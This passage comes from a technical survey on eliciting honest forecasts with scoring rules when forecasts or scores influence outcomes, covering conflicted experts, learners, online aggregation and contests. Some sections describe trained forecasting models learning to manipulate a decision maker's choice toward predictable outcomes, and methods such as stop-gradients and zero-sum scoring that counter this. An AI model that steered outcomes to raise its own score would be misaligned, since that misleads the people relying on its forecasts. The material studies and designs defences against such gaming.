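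G is therefore flat across all distributions with the same expected utility, so it doesn't penalize an expert for reporting the wrong one. Suppose a project will return 0, 50 or 100, with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. The expert can make the project look fairly safe by reporting probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, without lowering the expected score, because both distributions give an expected return of 50. A decision maker who cares about risk could include that in her utility function, but she would still elicit only one number, the expected utility.

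Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every payment scheme that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share pays 1 if the project makes a profit, and the price rises steadily from zero as the expert buys more. Reporting an expected value of m means buying m shares for a total of m²/2. If the true expected value is μ, he expects to earn mμ − m²/2, which is highest at m = μ. He then expects to earn μ²/2, so he also wants to recommend the project with the highest μ. The expert on solar and wind would expect to earn 0.080 by recommending wind and reporting 40%, compared with 0.056 from solar. The expected value reveals the whole forecast in this case because the only outcome that matters is whether the project makes a profit.

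The impossibility depends on actions that are nearly tied. Boeken and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the decision maker knows the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. If utility lies between 0 and 1, she can pay the expert her realized utility plus Δ times a strictly proper score scaled to the same range. Recommending a worse action would lose him more than Δ in expected utility and gain him at most Δ from the score, so he recommends the best action and forecasts all its outcomes honestly. He still has no strict incentive to be honest about the actions she does not take. In the wind and solar example, the gap is 1/15, so the score's weight could be just under 1/15.

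### Taking the reward out of predictability

In several of these examples, the forecaster gains by steering events towards outcomes that are easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding only how close the forecast is to the true probabilities, and not how predictable the outcome is. A single outcome isn't enough to measure this closeness, but repeated outcomes can be used to estimate it.

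For a yes-or-no event observed twice, their estimate takes a simple form. Let y₁ and y₂ equal 1 if the event happens on that occasion and 0 if it doesn't, and charge the forecaster

(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q).

If the occasions are independent and the event has probability p each time, the expected penalty for a forecast of q is (p − q)². This is zero when q = p, whatever the value of p, and positive otherwise, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer an event with a 99% chance to one with a 50% chance.

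The same charge would be neutral between a learner's strategies. The earlier proof that no strictly proper rule is neutral doesn't apply here, because it assumed that each payment depends on the report and a single action, while this charge depends on the report and two actions. The charge relies on those two actions being independent. A learner that always shows heads once and tails once, and reports 50%, faces a charge of −0.25 every time, so it is paid 0.25. To prevent this, the evaluator could roll the public die twice after hearing the report and have the learner apply the same procedure to each roll.

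### Experts with a stake in the decision

The expert on solar and wind cared which project the company chose only because the choice affected his score, but many advisers care about the decision for other reasons. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* gives the example of a strategy officer who asks a division head how likely demand for a new product is to be high, when the head's influence depends on whether the company develops it.

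Suppose the officer will approve development if the reported chance is at least 40%. Development is worth 1 to the division head, who thinks the chance is 35%. With a Brier score at a stake of 1, reporting 40% instead of 35% lowers her expected score by only 0.005 and gets development approved.

Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule. The officer pays a strictly proper score and subtracts whatever the division head gains from the decision her report produces:

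C(q, x) = S(q, x) − b(d(q), x),

where x is the demand that follows, d(q) is the decision after report q, and b is her benefit from that decision. When she adds her own benefit to this payment, the two cancel and only the score remains, so she does best by telling the truth. Boutilier proves that every strictly proper compensation rule has this form. His model assumes that the decision doesn't affect demand and that the officer observes demand either way, so the problem of untested advice doesn't arise.

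The officer also has to know the division head's interests. If he deducts 0.98 when development is really worth 1 to her, she still gains 0.02 from development. Overstating the chance by an amount d lowers her expected score by 2d², so she will lie only if her true estimate is less than 10 percentage points below the threshold. Boutilier derives general bounds of this kind and shows how to tighten them by making G curve more sharply near the points where the decision changes, because a small lie elsewhere doesn't affect the decision.

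The evaluator could compensate Even by taking away her winnings from the game and refunding her losses. She would then have nothing to gain by deceiving Odd. But only the score would matter to her, so the earlier problem would return and she would stop mixing.

When the decision varies continuously with the report, even a slight conflict of interest distorts the report. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, consider a city that decides how much to spend on flood barriers after asking experts about the chance of an extreme storm. Suppose the city spends $100 million times the reported probability, and its one expert privately receives 0.1% of the spending. Overstating the probability by d gains her $100,000 × d. If the city scores her with the Brier rule at a stake of $1 million, the overstatement also costs her $2 million × d². Her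 best exaggeration is therefore 2.5 percentage points, which makes the city overspend by $2.5 million. Doubling the stake would halve the exaggeration, but no finite stake would eliminate it.

Wüthrich and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for any payment scheme with a finite budget, when the experts have outside interests and the decision responds to their beliefs. For the flood barriers, the unavoidable distortion grows with the size of those interests relative to the budget and with the square of the decision's sensitivity to the forecasts, and it falls as the city consults more experts. For a family of piecewise-linear decision rules, they also design a scheme that nearly attains this limit by concentrating the payments where the decision is most sensitive. If the outside interest is a bribe, however, a large enough budget can keep the reports honest by making bribery unprofitable,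 because a construction company that wants larger barriers has to pay the experts more than they lose by lying.

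## Keeping the report from changing play

A learner scored on its report can raise its score by playing more predictably, and no strictly proper payment for one report and one action avoids this. An evaluator who wants to know how the learner would play if it weren't scored has to change the procedure instead of the scoring rule. She can draw the action herself, pay somebody else for the forecast, keep the payment small, or infer the probabilities from a different kind of choice. If the learner is an algorithm, she can also control which parts of it learn from the score.

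### Drawing the action from the report

The most direct way to make a report match a strategy is to use the report as the strategy. The learner reports q, the evaluator draws an action from q, and the learner receives that action's payoff. The learner can't misstate the odds of its next action, because q determines them.

But the learner may have no strict incentive to state one mixture over another. Against a 50/50 opponent, Even earns zero on average whether she states 50%, 63% or 100%. Adding a Brier score would only push her towards a pure strategy again.

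Shachat used his box of 100 cards to find out why people fail to play the equilibrium of a game that O'Neill introduced in 1987. Players may intend the equilibrium mixture but be bad at producing random sequences, or they may intend a different mixture. Records of their actions can't distinguish the two explanations. Drawing a card from the box randomises for them, which rules out the first. The mixtures they stated still differed from equilibrium, so they had intended a different mixture.

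Ochs (1995), in *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria*, also required players to choose a distribution. According to Shachat and colleagues, players in this group of experiments were often drawn to equal probabilities on some actions instead of the equilibrium proportions. One would expect round numbers from players who lose little or nothing by choosing them. In *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, players' stated distributions and resulting actions both differed greatly from equilibrium. The average choices fitted quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players choose better actions more often but still make mistakes, much as softmax learners do.

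An opponent can supply the incentive that the payoffs lack. *Learning a Mixed Strategy Equilibrium in the Laboratory* (Bloomfield, 1994) found that when others couldn't easily exploit predictable adjustments, a simple model of adapting to past results described players' adjustments well, but these adjustments did not lead to equilibrium. When Bloomfield made predictable players easier to exploit, they abandoned the simple pattern and moved closer to equilibrium. A stated mixture therefore reflects a player's opponents as well as her own inclinations.

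Romero and Rosokha recorded in detail how people use a mixing device. Their 124 subjects each played 60 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 95% chance after each round that the game would continue. In the first ten games, subjects chose each move themselves. In the next ten, they built a strategy but could override it. In the last forty, the software played the strategy for them, and they could revise it once, halfway through those forty.

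By the final twenty games, 67% of subjects had a strategy that randomised in at least one situation. About a third of these strategies were close to a familiar pure strategy, such as one with a 5% chance of cooperating where the pure version would always defect. An experimenter can't tell whether a subject intended that 5% or accidentally stopped the slider just short of zero.

The same experiment gives some evidence on whether stating a strategy changes play. Overall, subjects cooperated about as often as those in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which subjects could build only pure strategies. But their response to a partner's defection changed within the session. After a round in which a subject cooperated and her partner defected, she cooperated again 35% of the time when choosing her own moves, 27% when she could override her strategy, and 17% and then 12% once the software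 took over.

Romero and Rosokha offer three reasons: a strategy affects earnings in many rounds, building one makes people deliberate, and people learn as they play. They found a similar change in the pure-strategy experiment, so the option to mix isn't the main cause. But all subjects went through the stages in the same order, so learning can't be separated from the effect of having to state a strategy.

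A cleaner test gives the device to only some players. In *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, Friedman and Zhao (2021) varied whether players could state a mixture or only choose actions. They tested whether play was closer to the Nash equilibrium or to the maximin mixture, which gives a player the best guaranteed earnings. It was closer to the equilibrium in every treatment, so this finding doesn't depend on the device.

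People may also state a mixture because they like variety. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen ask whether randomising is a stable trait, meaning that people who mix over lotteries also mix in games. They measure randomising in four kinds of task, including games against other participants and problems in which one option is plainly better than the other. Mixing in such a problem can only lower a subject's expected earnings, and there is no opponent to outwit, so a subject who mixes must have some other reason.

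### Paying an observer instead

The evaluator can score an observer instead of the learner, as Palfrey and Wang did with observers of laboratory games. The observer sees the results so far, reports a probability for the learner's next action, and earns S(q, a). The learner earns only v(a), so the score gives it no reason to change its play, as long as it never sees the forecast and has no share in the observer's pay. If Even could share that pay, she would show heads every time, and the Brier score would pay the pair λ a round instead of 0.50λ.

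The evaluator gets the observer's honest belief about the learner, which may be far from σ. Suppose a learner plays heads 70% of the time, and an observer who initially considered every probability of heads equally likely has watched 20 rounds. If she saw h heads, she should report (h + 1)/22, which will typically miss 70% by nine or ten percentage points. Watching more rounds improves the forecast only if the strategy stays the same. If the learner changes strategy, the forecast will lag behind.

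An evaluator with the same record could do this calculation herself. An observer is worth paying only if the observer knows something more, such as how the player behaved in other games or how the program works. The evaluator can test whether the observer's forecasts score better than forecasts based on a simple count of past actions.

### Paying very little

A small payment is attractive because it barely changes a softmax learner's strategy. Suppose the first of two actions earns $1 more than the second, and the learner's temperature is also $1. If the evaluator wants the logarithmic score to shift the strategy by no more than about one percentage point, she can set λ at 5 cents. The learner then plays the first action 74.1% of the time, compared with 73.1% without the payment.

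That stake gives the learner little incentive to report honestly. If it rounds its report up to 80%, its expected logarithmic score falls by 0.010, so it loses 0.05 cents a round, or 5 cents over 100 rounds. An algorithm that optimises exactly would respond to so small a loss, but a person who finds it tiresome to think about her odds might not. The evaluator would also need about 20,000 draws to distinguish 73.1% from 74.1% reliably, so she would struggle to confirm that the distortion is as small as she intended.

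A payoff maximizer whose actions tie will stop mixing at any positive stake. Real people may ignore very small sums, but a stake too small to change their mixtures can also be too small to make them report truthfully. Suppose Even disregards any difference of less than a cent a round. Under the Brier score, switching from 50/50 to a pure strategy gains her 0.50λ, so she keeps mixing as long as the stake λ is below 2 cents. But the most she can lose by misreporting a 50/50 mixture is also 0.50λ, when she reports that she is certain to play one action, so at any stake below 2 cents she will not care what she reports.

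### Paying for one task drawn at random

Experimental economists often give a subject several tasks and pay her for only one, drawn at random at the end. This stops her from using one task as insurance for another. A player who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma might overstate the chance that her partner will defect, so that her forecast pays well when the game goes badly. If she is paid for only one of the two, a good forecast can't make up for a bad game, and a player who maximizes expected utility does best to treat them separately.

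The separation fails when she forecasts her own action. Suppose a fair coin decides whether she receives her earnings from the game or λ times her score. A learner that values payments in proportion to their size then expects

½ Σ σ(a) v(a) + ½ λ Σ σ(a) S(q, a),

which is half of what it would expect if the evaluator paid both. Halving the total for every plan doesn't change which plan is best. With λ = 1 and a 50/50 opponent, Even expects 0.25 from an honest even mixture and 0.50 from an honest pure strategy, so she still stops mixing. The coin determines which payment she receives, but her action determines the size of both.

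Drawing one round to score from many doesn't help much either. If the evaluator pays the earnings from all 20 rounds and scores one drawn afterwards, the relative stake in each round is λ/20, which has the drawbacks of any small stake. If she instead pays the earnings from only one randomly drawn round, whether or not it is the scored one, each round counts towards each payment with probability 1/20, and the relative stake is λ again.

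The experimenter could tell the learner in advance which rounds pay earnings and which round she will score, so that scoring doesn't change how it plays in the paying rounds. In the scored round, however, the learner can play a pure strategy and report that, so the report won't describe how it plays in the other rounds. To measure how much the scored players' behavior has changed, she could compare them with a group of subjects who play the same game but make no forecasts.

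### Inferring probabilities from what the learner would pay

An evaluator can also learn how often someone expects to do something by offering to sell her a small reward for each time she does it. In 2022, Carrera and co-authors applied this to gym attendance. A member who expects to go eight times next month should value a bonus of $1 a visit at about $8.

For a learner, let V(b) be the highest total it can expect when heads brings an extra payment of b, and let p(b) be the probability of heads in the plan that achieves it. If the bonus rises by a small amount ε, the learner can keep its old plan and gain εp(b), so V rises by at least that much. If the bonus then falls back, the learner can keep its new plan and lose εp(b + ε), so V can't have risen by more than that. Therefore

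p(b) ≤ [V(b + ε) − V(b)]/ε ≤ p(b + ε).

If the learner's strategy responds smoothly to the bonus, the two bounds converge as ε shrinks, and V'(b) = p(b). The learner does adjust its play to the bonus, but its gain from adjusting is proportional to ε², so its contribution to the ratio goes to zero. Economists call this result the envelope theorem.

To find out how much the learner values the bonus, the evaluator asks for the most it would pay and then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated amount, the learner buys the bonus at that price. Otherwise it plays without the bonus. The stated amount affects whether the learner buys but not what it pays, so the learner does best to state its true value. The evaluator can complete only a few of these sales, chosen at random, and tell the other learners before play that they will receive no bonus, so that most learners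 play under their ordinary incentives.

The method works for the softmax learner but not for Even. The table shows what each would pay for a 10-cent bonus on one action or the other.

| Learner | Price for a bonus on the first action | Price for a bonus on the second action | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, temperature $1, first action earns $1 more | 7.4 cents | 2.8 cents | 10.2 cents |
| Even, against a 50/50 opponent | 10 cents | 10 cents | 20 cents |

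The first learner's price of 7.4 cents implies a probability of 74%, close to the true 73.1%. Even would switch to whichever action carried the bonus, so she would pay the full 10 cents for either, just as she could make either side of the stranger's bet win. Probabilities add up to one, so the prices should add up to roughly the bonus. A much larger sum means that the bonus is changing the strategy.

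If a person rounds her price for a 10-cent bonus to the nearest cent, the probability inferred from it can be off by up to five percentage points. A larger bonus would reduce this error but change her play more, so it is better to sell the same small bonus for 100 rounds at once. A person may also pay extra for a bonus because she wants to change her behaviour. A gym member who wishes she exercised more might pay $10 for a bonus of $1 per visit because it would motivate her to go, and the evaluator would then infer that she expected ten visits when she expected eight. Even without that motive, the price reflects what she expects to do, which can differ from what she does.

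### Keeping the score out of an algorithm's choices

An evaluator can separate an algorithm's choice of actions from its report in a way that is not possible with a person. Engineers train many programs by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers in the direction that most increases some objective. They can insert a stop-gradient, an instruction to use a value in the calculation but treat it as a constant when working out the adjustment. An evaluator could therefore train the part that chooses actions on v(a) alone, and the part that produces the report on S(q, a), with a stop-gradient on the action probabilities.

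Treutlein and Hudson analyse what this does to forecasts that influence an event. If a forecast of q makes the probability f(q), the adjustment under a stop-gradient is proportional to

G''(q)(f(q) − q).

This raises a forecast that is too low, lowers one that is too high, and is zero when the forecast is accurate. The full adjustment would also include G'(q) f'(q), the term that rewards the forecaster for its influence.

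In the bank-run example, the highest-scoring forecast was an inaccurate 100%. With a stop-gradient and small adjustments, a forecast that starts above 60% settles at 90%, and one that starts below 60% settles at 10%. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the starting point determines whether a run is likely, and nothing in the procedure favors the better result. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest forecasters would predict only what they can't influence.

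Training on recorded outcomes has the same effect on average, because the program adjusts its forecast to an outcome that has already occurred. But policy gradients, a common method in reinforcement learning, can estimate how changing the forecast affects the average score, including by changing the outcome. An engineer who trains many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one may also select a version that influences outcomes, even if every training adjustment used a stop-gradient. Hudson adds that a program may learn to search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score.

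A program may write its report and then choose an action with the report in view. If training credits the score to the action as well as the report, the program learns to act predictably. Crediting the score only to the report does not fully prevent this, because writing "certainly heads" may make heads more likely, and training would then favor such reports. The evaluator also has to hide the report from the part of the program that chooses the action.

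Shared parameters can also let the report change play. In the extreme case, a single parameter w sets both the log-odds of showing heads and the log-odds in the report, so the report is always accurate. Under the logarithmic score with a stop-gradient, each heads still raises w in proportion to 1 − q, and each tails lowers it in proportion to q. These adjustments cancel on average, but the effects of chance runs of heads or tails accumulate because the program is learning to imitate its own past actions. If it starts at 50/50, the rate of adjustment is 0.1, and its earnings don't counteract the drift, its chance of heads will typically have moved by roughly 12 percentage points after 100 rounds.

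A second stop-gradient prevents this by letting the report use the shared parameters without adjusting them. The report may then be less accurate, because the shared parameters are no longer trained to improve it. To check whether the score still affects play, a developer can train another copy from the same starting point without any score and compare the two copies' action probabilities, which she can usually read from the computer's memory.

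### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's joint scoring rules address the earlier problem of the forecaster who steers a decision maker towards an action with a predictable result. Hudson removes the reward for this by paying each of n forecasters only for doing better than the rest. After outcome x of the chosen action, forecaster i receives

S(qᵢ, x) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ S(qⱼ, x),

where S is an ordinary strictly proper rule, each q is a forecast for the chosen action, and the sum runs over the other forecasters. The payments add up to zero. If everyone forecasts accurately, a more predictable outcome raises all their ordinary scores equally and leaves the differences at zero.

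The decision maker also needs a suitable way to combine the forecasts. In Hudson's main theorem she is optimistic. She judges each action by the most favorable forecast anyone has given for it, and takes the action that looks best. If there are at least two forecasters and they all know the true probabilities, it is an equilibrium for all of them to be honest. In every equilibrium, she takes the action she would choose if she knew these probabilities herself, and everyone forecasts that action's results honestly.

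The proof starts from the fact that an honest forecaster never expects a negative payment, because no rival can expect a higher ordinary score. Since the payments sum to zero, everyone must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. If someone oversells a poor action and the decision maker takes it, a rival could describe that action honestly without changing her choice, since she looks only at the most favorable forecast, and he would then expect more than zero. If nobody oversells but someone misdescribes the best action, a rival could describe it honestly, which would get it chosen, and he would again expect more than zero, so neither case can be an equilibrium.

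Hudson illustrates the original problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision maker who wants success chooses between an action that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 25% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, a lone forecaster expects a score of −0.693 if he is honest. If he claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, she takes the worse one and he expects −0.562. With an honest rival and an optimistic decision maker, the same lie doesn't change her choice and lowers his expected payment from zero to −0.22.

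With this arrangement, the decision maker doesn't have to take bad actions at random or put a value on every outcome, as she does when she pays an expert in shares. Hudson also proves that among symmetric schemes, which treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this result. The main drawback is that forecasters have no strict incentive to be accurate about the actions she doesn't take. She can give them one by taking an action they disagree about whenever there is one, but then a small error in any forecast can determine what she does.

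Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately training forecasting models on the effect their forecasts had on the decision. Models trained on an ordinary score became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all the actions improved at first but then got much worse, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving.

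In a second experiment, Hudson retrained models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Scoring a model against an identical copy of itself worked about as well as blocking the gradient through the decision, as expected, since the two methods make almost the same adjustments. Scoring two slightly different forecasts from the same model worked faster and gave the decision maker better results. Hudson suspects that this version led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. These results come from a toy environment, and the theorem still assumes that all forecasters know the truth, which is a serious restriction.

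Applying the same subtraction to a learner's report on its own play makes the restriction clear. Suppose an evaluator pays the learner its Brier score minus an observer's score. If the observer always knows σ, an honest learner expects zero from every strategy, and any false report lowers its expected payment. The payment then encourages honesty and is neutral between strategies. The proof that no strictly proper rule is neutral doesn't apply, because the payment also depends on the observer's report.

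If the observer's forecast is r instead of σ, an honest learner's expected score is D(σ ‖ r), so it gains by playing differently from the forecast. Against an observer who reports 70% heads, a learner that always shows heads and reports this expects 0.18, while one that always shows tails and reports this expects 0.98. The learner also gains by basing its play on a coin flip that the observer can't see. To prevent this, the evaluator would need an observer that has all the information the learner has when it reports, such as a copy of the program that receives the same random numbers.

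## Scoring learners over many rounds

Evaluators who score the same forecasters repeatedly often use the scores for more than payment. They may rely more on forecasters who have done well, or give a prize to the one with the best total score. A forecaster then cares about her future influence or her chance of winning the prize, and honest reporting is best for her only if it also maximizes that influence or chance.

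### Experts and an aggregator

In the problem that computer scientists call prediction with expert advice, several experts forecast a series of yes-or-no events, and a program, the aggregator, combines their forecasts into its own. Each round has four steps:

1. Each expert forms a belief and reports a probability, which may differ from that belief.
2. The aggregator announces its own probability, using the reports and a weight for each expert.
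3. The event happens or doesn't.
4. The aggregator scores every report and updates the weights.

The goal is for the aggregator to have low regret, which here means a total score close to that of the best single expert. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks to zero, and computer scientists say that the aggregator has no regret.

In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers study experts who want as much weight as possible. Their motivating example is FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined election polls, gave more weight to pollsters with better records, and published its ratings of them. A pollster with a low rating could lose business.

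Let w be an expert's current weight, and suppose the aggregator multiplies it by f(q, a) when she reports q and outcome a follows. If her belief is σ, she expects a new weight of

w Σ σ(a) f(q, a).

An expert's report cannot change her current weight w, so reporting her true belief is her only best choice, whatever that belief is, exactly when f is a strictly proper scoring rule. Roughgarden and Schrijvers call such an update strictly incentive-compatible. It remains so if experts collude and share their weight afterwards, because a group's expected total weight is the sum of its members' expected weights, which is highest when each member reports her own belief.

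The standard update multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − η × error, where the small number η sets the speed of adjustment. Using squared error makes the update a form of the Brier score, so experts do best by reporting their true beliefs. The update rewards exaggeration if it uses absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, because it then becomes the linear rule. FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error when Roughgarden and Schrijvers wrote.

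An aggregator that wants a low absolute error can still use a strictly proper rule for the weights, but the mismatch weakens its error guarantee. If it always predicts the outcome with more weight behind it, its total error in the worst case is about twice the best expert's when the experts are honest, and close to four times when they exaggerate under the standard update. Updating the weights by the spherical rule keeps the experts honest and limits the ratio to 2 + √2, or about 3.4. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also prove that when experts are selfish and absolute error is the measure, no natural algorithm can make the regret per round vanish, even if it randomizes its forecasts.

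### When influence is a share of the total

Doubling every expert's weight would not change anyone's influence. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, therefore assume that an expert wants a larger share of the total weight, which is the probability that the aggregator adopts her forecast in the next round. Under this assumption, a strictly proper update no longer guarantees honest forecasts, because the total weight depends on the outcome.

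Suppose two experts have equal weights and both believe that rain has a 90% chance. The aggregator uses the standard update with squared error and η = 1/2, then divides each weight by the total. If it stays dry, both experts lose a lot of weight, so each remaining unit is a larger share of the total. An expert therefore gains by reporting a lower chance of rain than she believes. If her rival is honest, her best report is about 85%, although this raises her expected share only from 50% to 50.04%. Dividing by the total has the same effect as doubling a Brier score whenever the action is heads, because both multiply the score by an amount that depends on the outcome.

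Freeman and colleagues repair this with an algorithm called Weighted-Score Update, which adds and subtracts instead of dividing. Let πᵢ be expert i's share and sᵢ her score in the round, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her new share is

πᵢ′ = πᵢ [1 + η(sᵢ − s̄)], where s̄ = Σ πⱼ sⱼ.

Experts who beat the weighted average s̄ gain what the others lose, so the shares still add up to one. An expert's score also raises the average she has to beat, but only in proportion to her share. Collecting the terms that contain sᵢ gives

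πᵢ′ = η πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) sᵢ + terms that her report can't affect.

Her expected new share therefore increases linearly with her expected score, so honest reporting maximizes it under a strictly proper score. The other terms depend on the outcome, but adding them does not change which report is best.

In a one-round example with η = 1/2, two experts each start with a 50% share. Expert A reports a 90% chance of rain and Expert B reports 60%. The score is 1 − (1 − q(a))², the Brier score rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

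| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A's score | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Expert B's score | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Weighted average | 0.915 | 0.415 |
| Expert A's new share | 51.9% | 44.4% |
| Expert B's new share | 48.1% | 55.6% |

If A believes 90%, she expects a new share of 51.1%. Reporting 85% would lower that expected share by about 0.03 percentage points, whereas under the standard update the same report could have helped her.

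The update comes from wagering mechanisms, in which forecasters bet against each other on the accuracy of their reports. Each expert in effect bets a fraction η of her share. If experts bet their whole share, one bad round could leave a good expert with almost nothing, and she might need a long time to recover.

The limit on regret follows from the best expert's share. With K experts it starts at 1/K, and it can never exceed 1, however often she beats the average. Freeman and colleagues take the logarithm of her final share and use the fact that ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x² when x is at least −1/2. Over T rounds, this gives

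regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT,

and choosing η = √(ln K / T) makes the limit 2√(T ln K). With ten experts, that is about 96 points over 1,000 rounds, or 0.1 a round, and about 960 points over 100,000 rounds, or 0.01 a round. For scores in general, no algorithm can improve on this rate of growth, even with honest experts.

Freeman and colleagues tested the algorithm on forecasts of American football games that visitors had submitted to FiveThirtyEight. It did almost exactly as well as the standard update on the same forecasts. This comparison favors the standard update, because people might have misreported their forecasts if the standard update had been in use. Both did worse than Hedge, an algorithm that can exploit the shape of squared error but doesn't guarantee honest reporting.

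They also consider an aggregator that sees only the forecast of the one expert it picks. The aggregator divides her loss by the probability of picking her, much as the decision maker who tests one action at random scales up that action's score. It also sometimes picks an expert uniformly at random, to keep this probability from getting too small. Experts still have an incentive to report honestly, but the regret guarantee weakens from order T^(1/2) to order T^(2/3).

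None of this removes the incentive to become predictable. Suppose Even and an observer each start with a 50% share, both forecast Even's next move, and the observer always reports 50/50. With η = 1/2, Even's share stays at 50% if she mixes evenly and reports 50/50, but rises to 53.1% after one round if she always shows heads and reports heads with certainty.

### Contests with a single prize

A contest is an extreme case, because only the top score counts. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true probability is 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob reports 90%, and Charlie reports 10%. Bob has the best score if the event happens and Charlie has the best score if it doesn't, so Alice can't win even though she is the best forecaster. She would win half the time if she reported 0% or 100%.

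Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) proves that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. When the number of yes-or-no events and the rivals' reports are fixed, there are only finitely many sets of outcomes in which a forecaster could win. She has infinitely many possible reports, so some of them must win in exactly the same cases.

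People do exploit contests. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, to forecast college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

The solution that Witkowski and colleagues propose is a lottery with odds that depend on the scores. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins with probability

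1/n + (1/n)(sᵢ − average score of the others).

These probabilities are never negative and always add up to one. As in the Weighted-Score Update, each forecaster's chance rises in a straight line with her own score. Dividing each score by the total would also produce valid probabilities, but it would distort reports just as it did for the experts' weights. In Alice's contest, the lottery gives these chances:

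| Forecaster | Report | Chance if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 50% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Bob | 90% | 50.7% | 10.7% | 30.7% |
| Charlie | 10% | 10.7% | 50.7% | 30.7% |

If Alice reported 100%, her chance of winning would fall to 30.3%. But she still loses more often than she wins, and no forecaster's chance of winning such a lottery can exceed 2/n.

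For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest reporting is then the best strategy for forecasters who think the events are independent and that information about one doesn't help predict the others. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

That can take a very large number of events. With 100 forecasters, even a perfect one wins at most 2% of the lotteries on average, so luck matters for a long time. Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number of events must grow at least in proportion to n ln n. They propose a faster method, which picks the winner at random with probability proportional to

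e^(η × total score).

When η is small, changing one report changes this probability slightly, and almost in proportion to the change in score. Forecasters may still gain by shading their reports, but only a little. For η below 1/4, any report more than 4η from a forecaster's belief is worse for her than some other report, whatever her rivals do.

We can compare the two methods by their guarantees when the organiser wants a 95% chance of picking someone whose average squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is within 0.1 of the best.

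| Forecasters | Events that suffice with lotteries | Events that suffice with noisy selection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 444,000 | about 166,000 |
| 10,000 | about 68 million | about 258,000 |

The last column uses a setting that limits misreports to one percentage point. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real contest might need far fewer events. Even so, Kaggle's 2017 contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of only 2,278 events.

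### Hedging by the leader

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that giving the prize to the highest total can reward misreporting even in a long contest. Many organisers use this format because they wrongly believe that exaggeration stops helping once there are enough events. In the paper's counterexample, one forecaster knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, while her rivals know nothing and believe 50%. She does better if she hedges by moving her reports halfway towards 50%, to 30% or 70%.

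Suppose the rivals report exactly 50%, which gives them an average squared error of 0.25, and a fraction k of the outcomes are surprises, meaning that they go against the informed forecaster's prediction. If she is honest, her average squared error is 0.01 + 0.80k, so she wins when k is below 30%. If she hedges, her error is 0.09 + 0.40k, so she wins when k is below 40%. Hedging lowers her expected score but keeps her ahead in an unlucky run where between 30% and 40% of the outcomes are surprises. MacKay hedged in the same way when he was leading his football tournament.

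Monroe and colleagues prove that with 32 or more events, this hedge gives a better chance of winning than any nearly honest set of reports, as long as the rivals are nearly honest too. No equilibrium of such a contest is therefore close to honest, however many events there are. But the gain from hedging is small. With 32 events and rivals at 50%, an honest informed forecaster already has a 99.92% chance of winning, and hedging raises it to about 99.999%. With more events the difference becomes negligible. A forecaster who cares only about winning would still hedge, but valuing an accurate record even slightly might be enough to keep her honest.

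Two closely matched forecasters stay roughly honest if each is unsure enough about the other's reports, because near an even contest the chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with the score. More events help at first by adding uncertainty, but eventually the better forecaster becomes clear and the contest is no longer close. With more than two strong forecasters, each has to beat the best of the others, which again favors exaggeration. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organisers show less on the leaderboard, so that contestants don't know how far ahead or behind they are.

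### Experts who plan ahead

Under the Weighted-Score Update, an expert who looks only one round ahead does best by reporting honestly. An expert who cares about later rounds may gain by misreporting, because her share in the next round also affects how fast it can grow afterwards. The factor πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) is largest when her share is one half, so her future influence is a curved function of her present share. Bonuses and prizes can encourage misreporting for the same reason: they lead an expert to maximize a curved function of a proper score. In the examples that Freeman and colleagues found, the gain from misreporting to influence later rounds was negligible, but they leave open whether it always is.

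Freeman and colleagues also offer an algorithm under which experts who plan ahead do best by reporting exactly what they believe. It holds an event lottery for every past round and adopts the forecast of the expert who has won the most lotteries. They could not prove that it has no regret. On their football data it did worse than the simpler Weighted-Score Update, particularly with many experts, and they expect the Weighted-Score Update to be the better choice in practice.

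Frongillo and colleagues prove a guarantee by accepting small misreports. They use the same noisy selection as in their contests, but apply it in every round to choose whose forecast to adopt. This is a standard algorithm, multiplicative weights in its exponential form. If experts avoid reports that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do, the aggregator's regret is at most

2√(10 T ln n),

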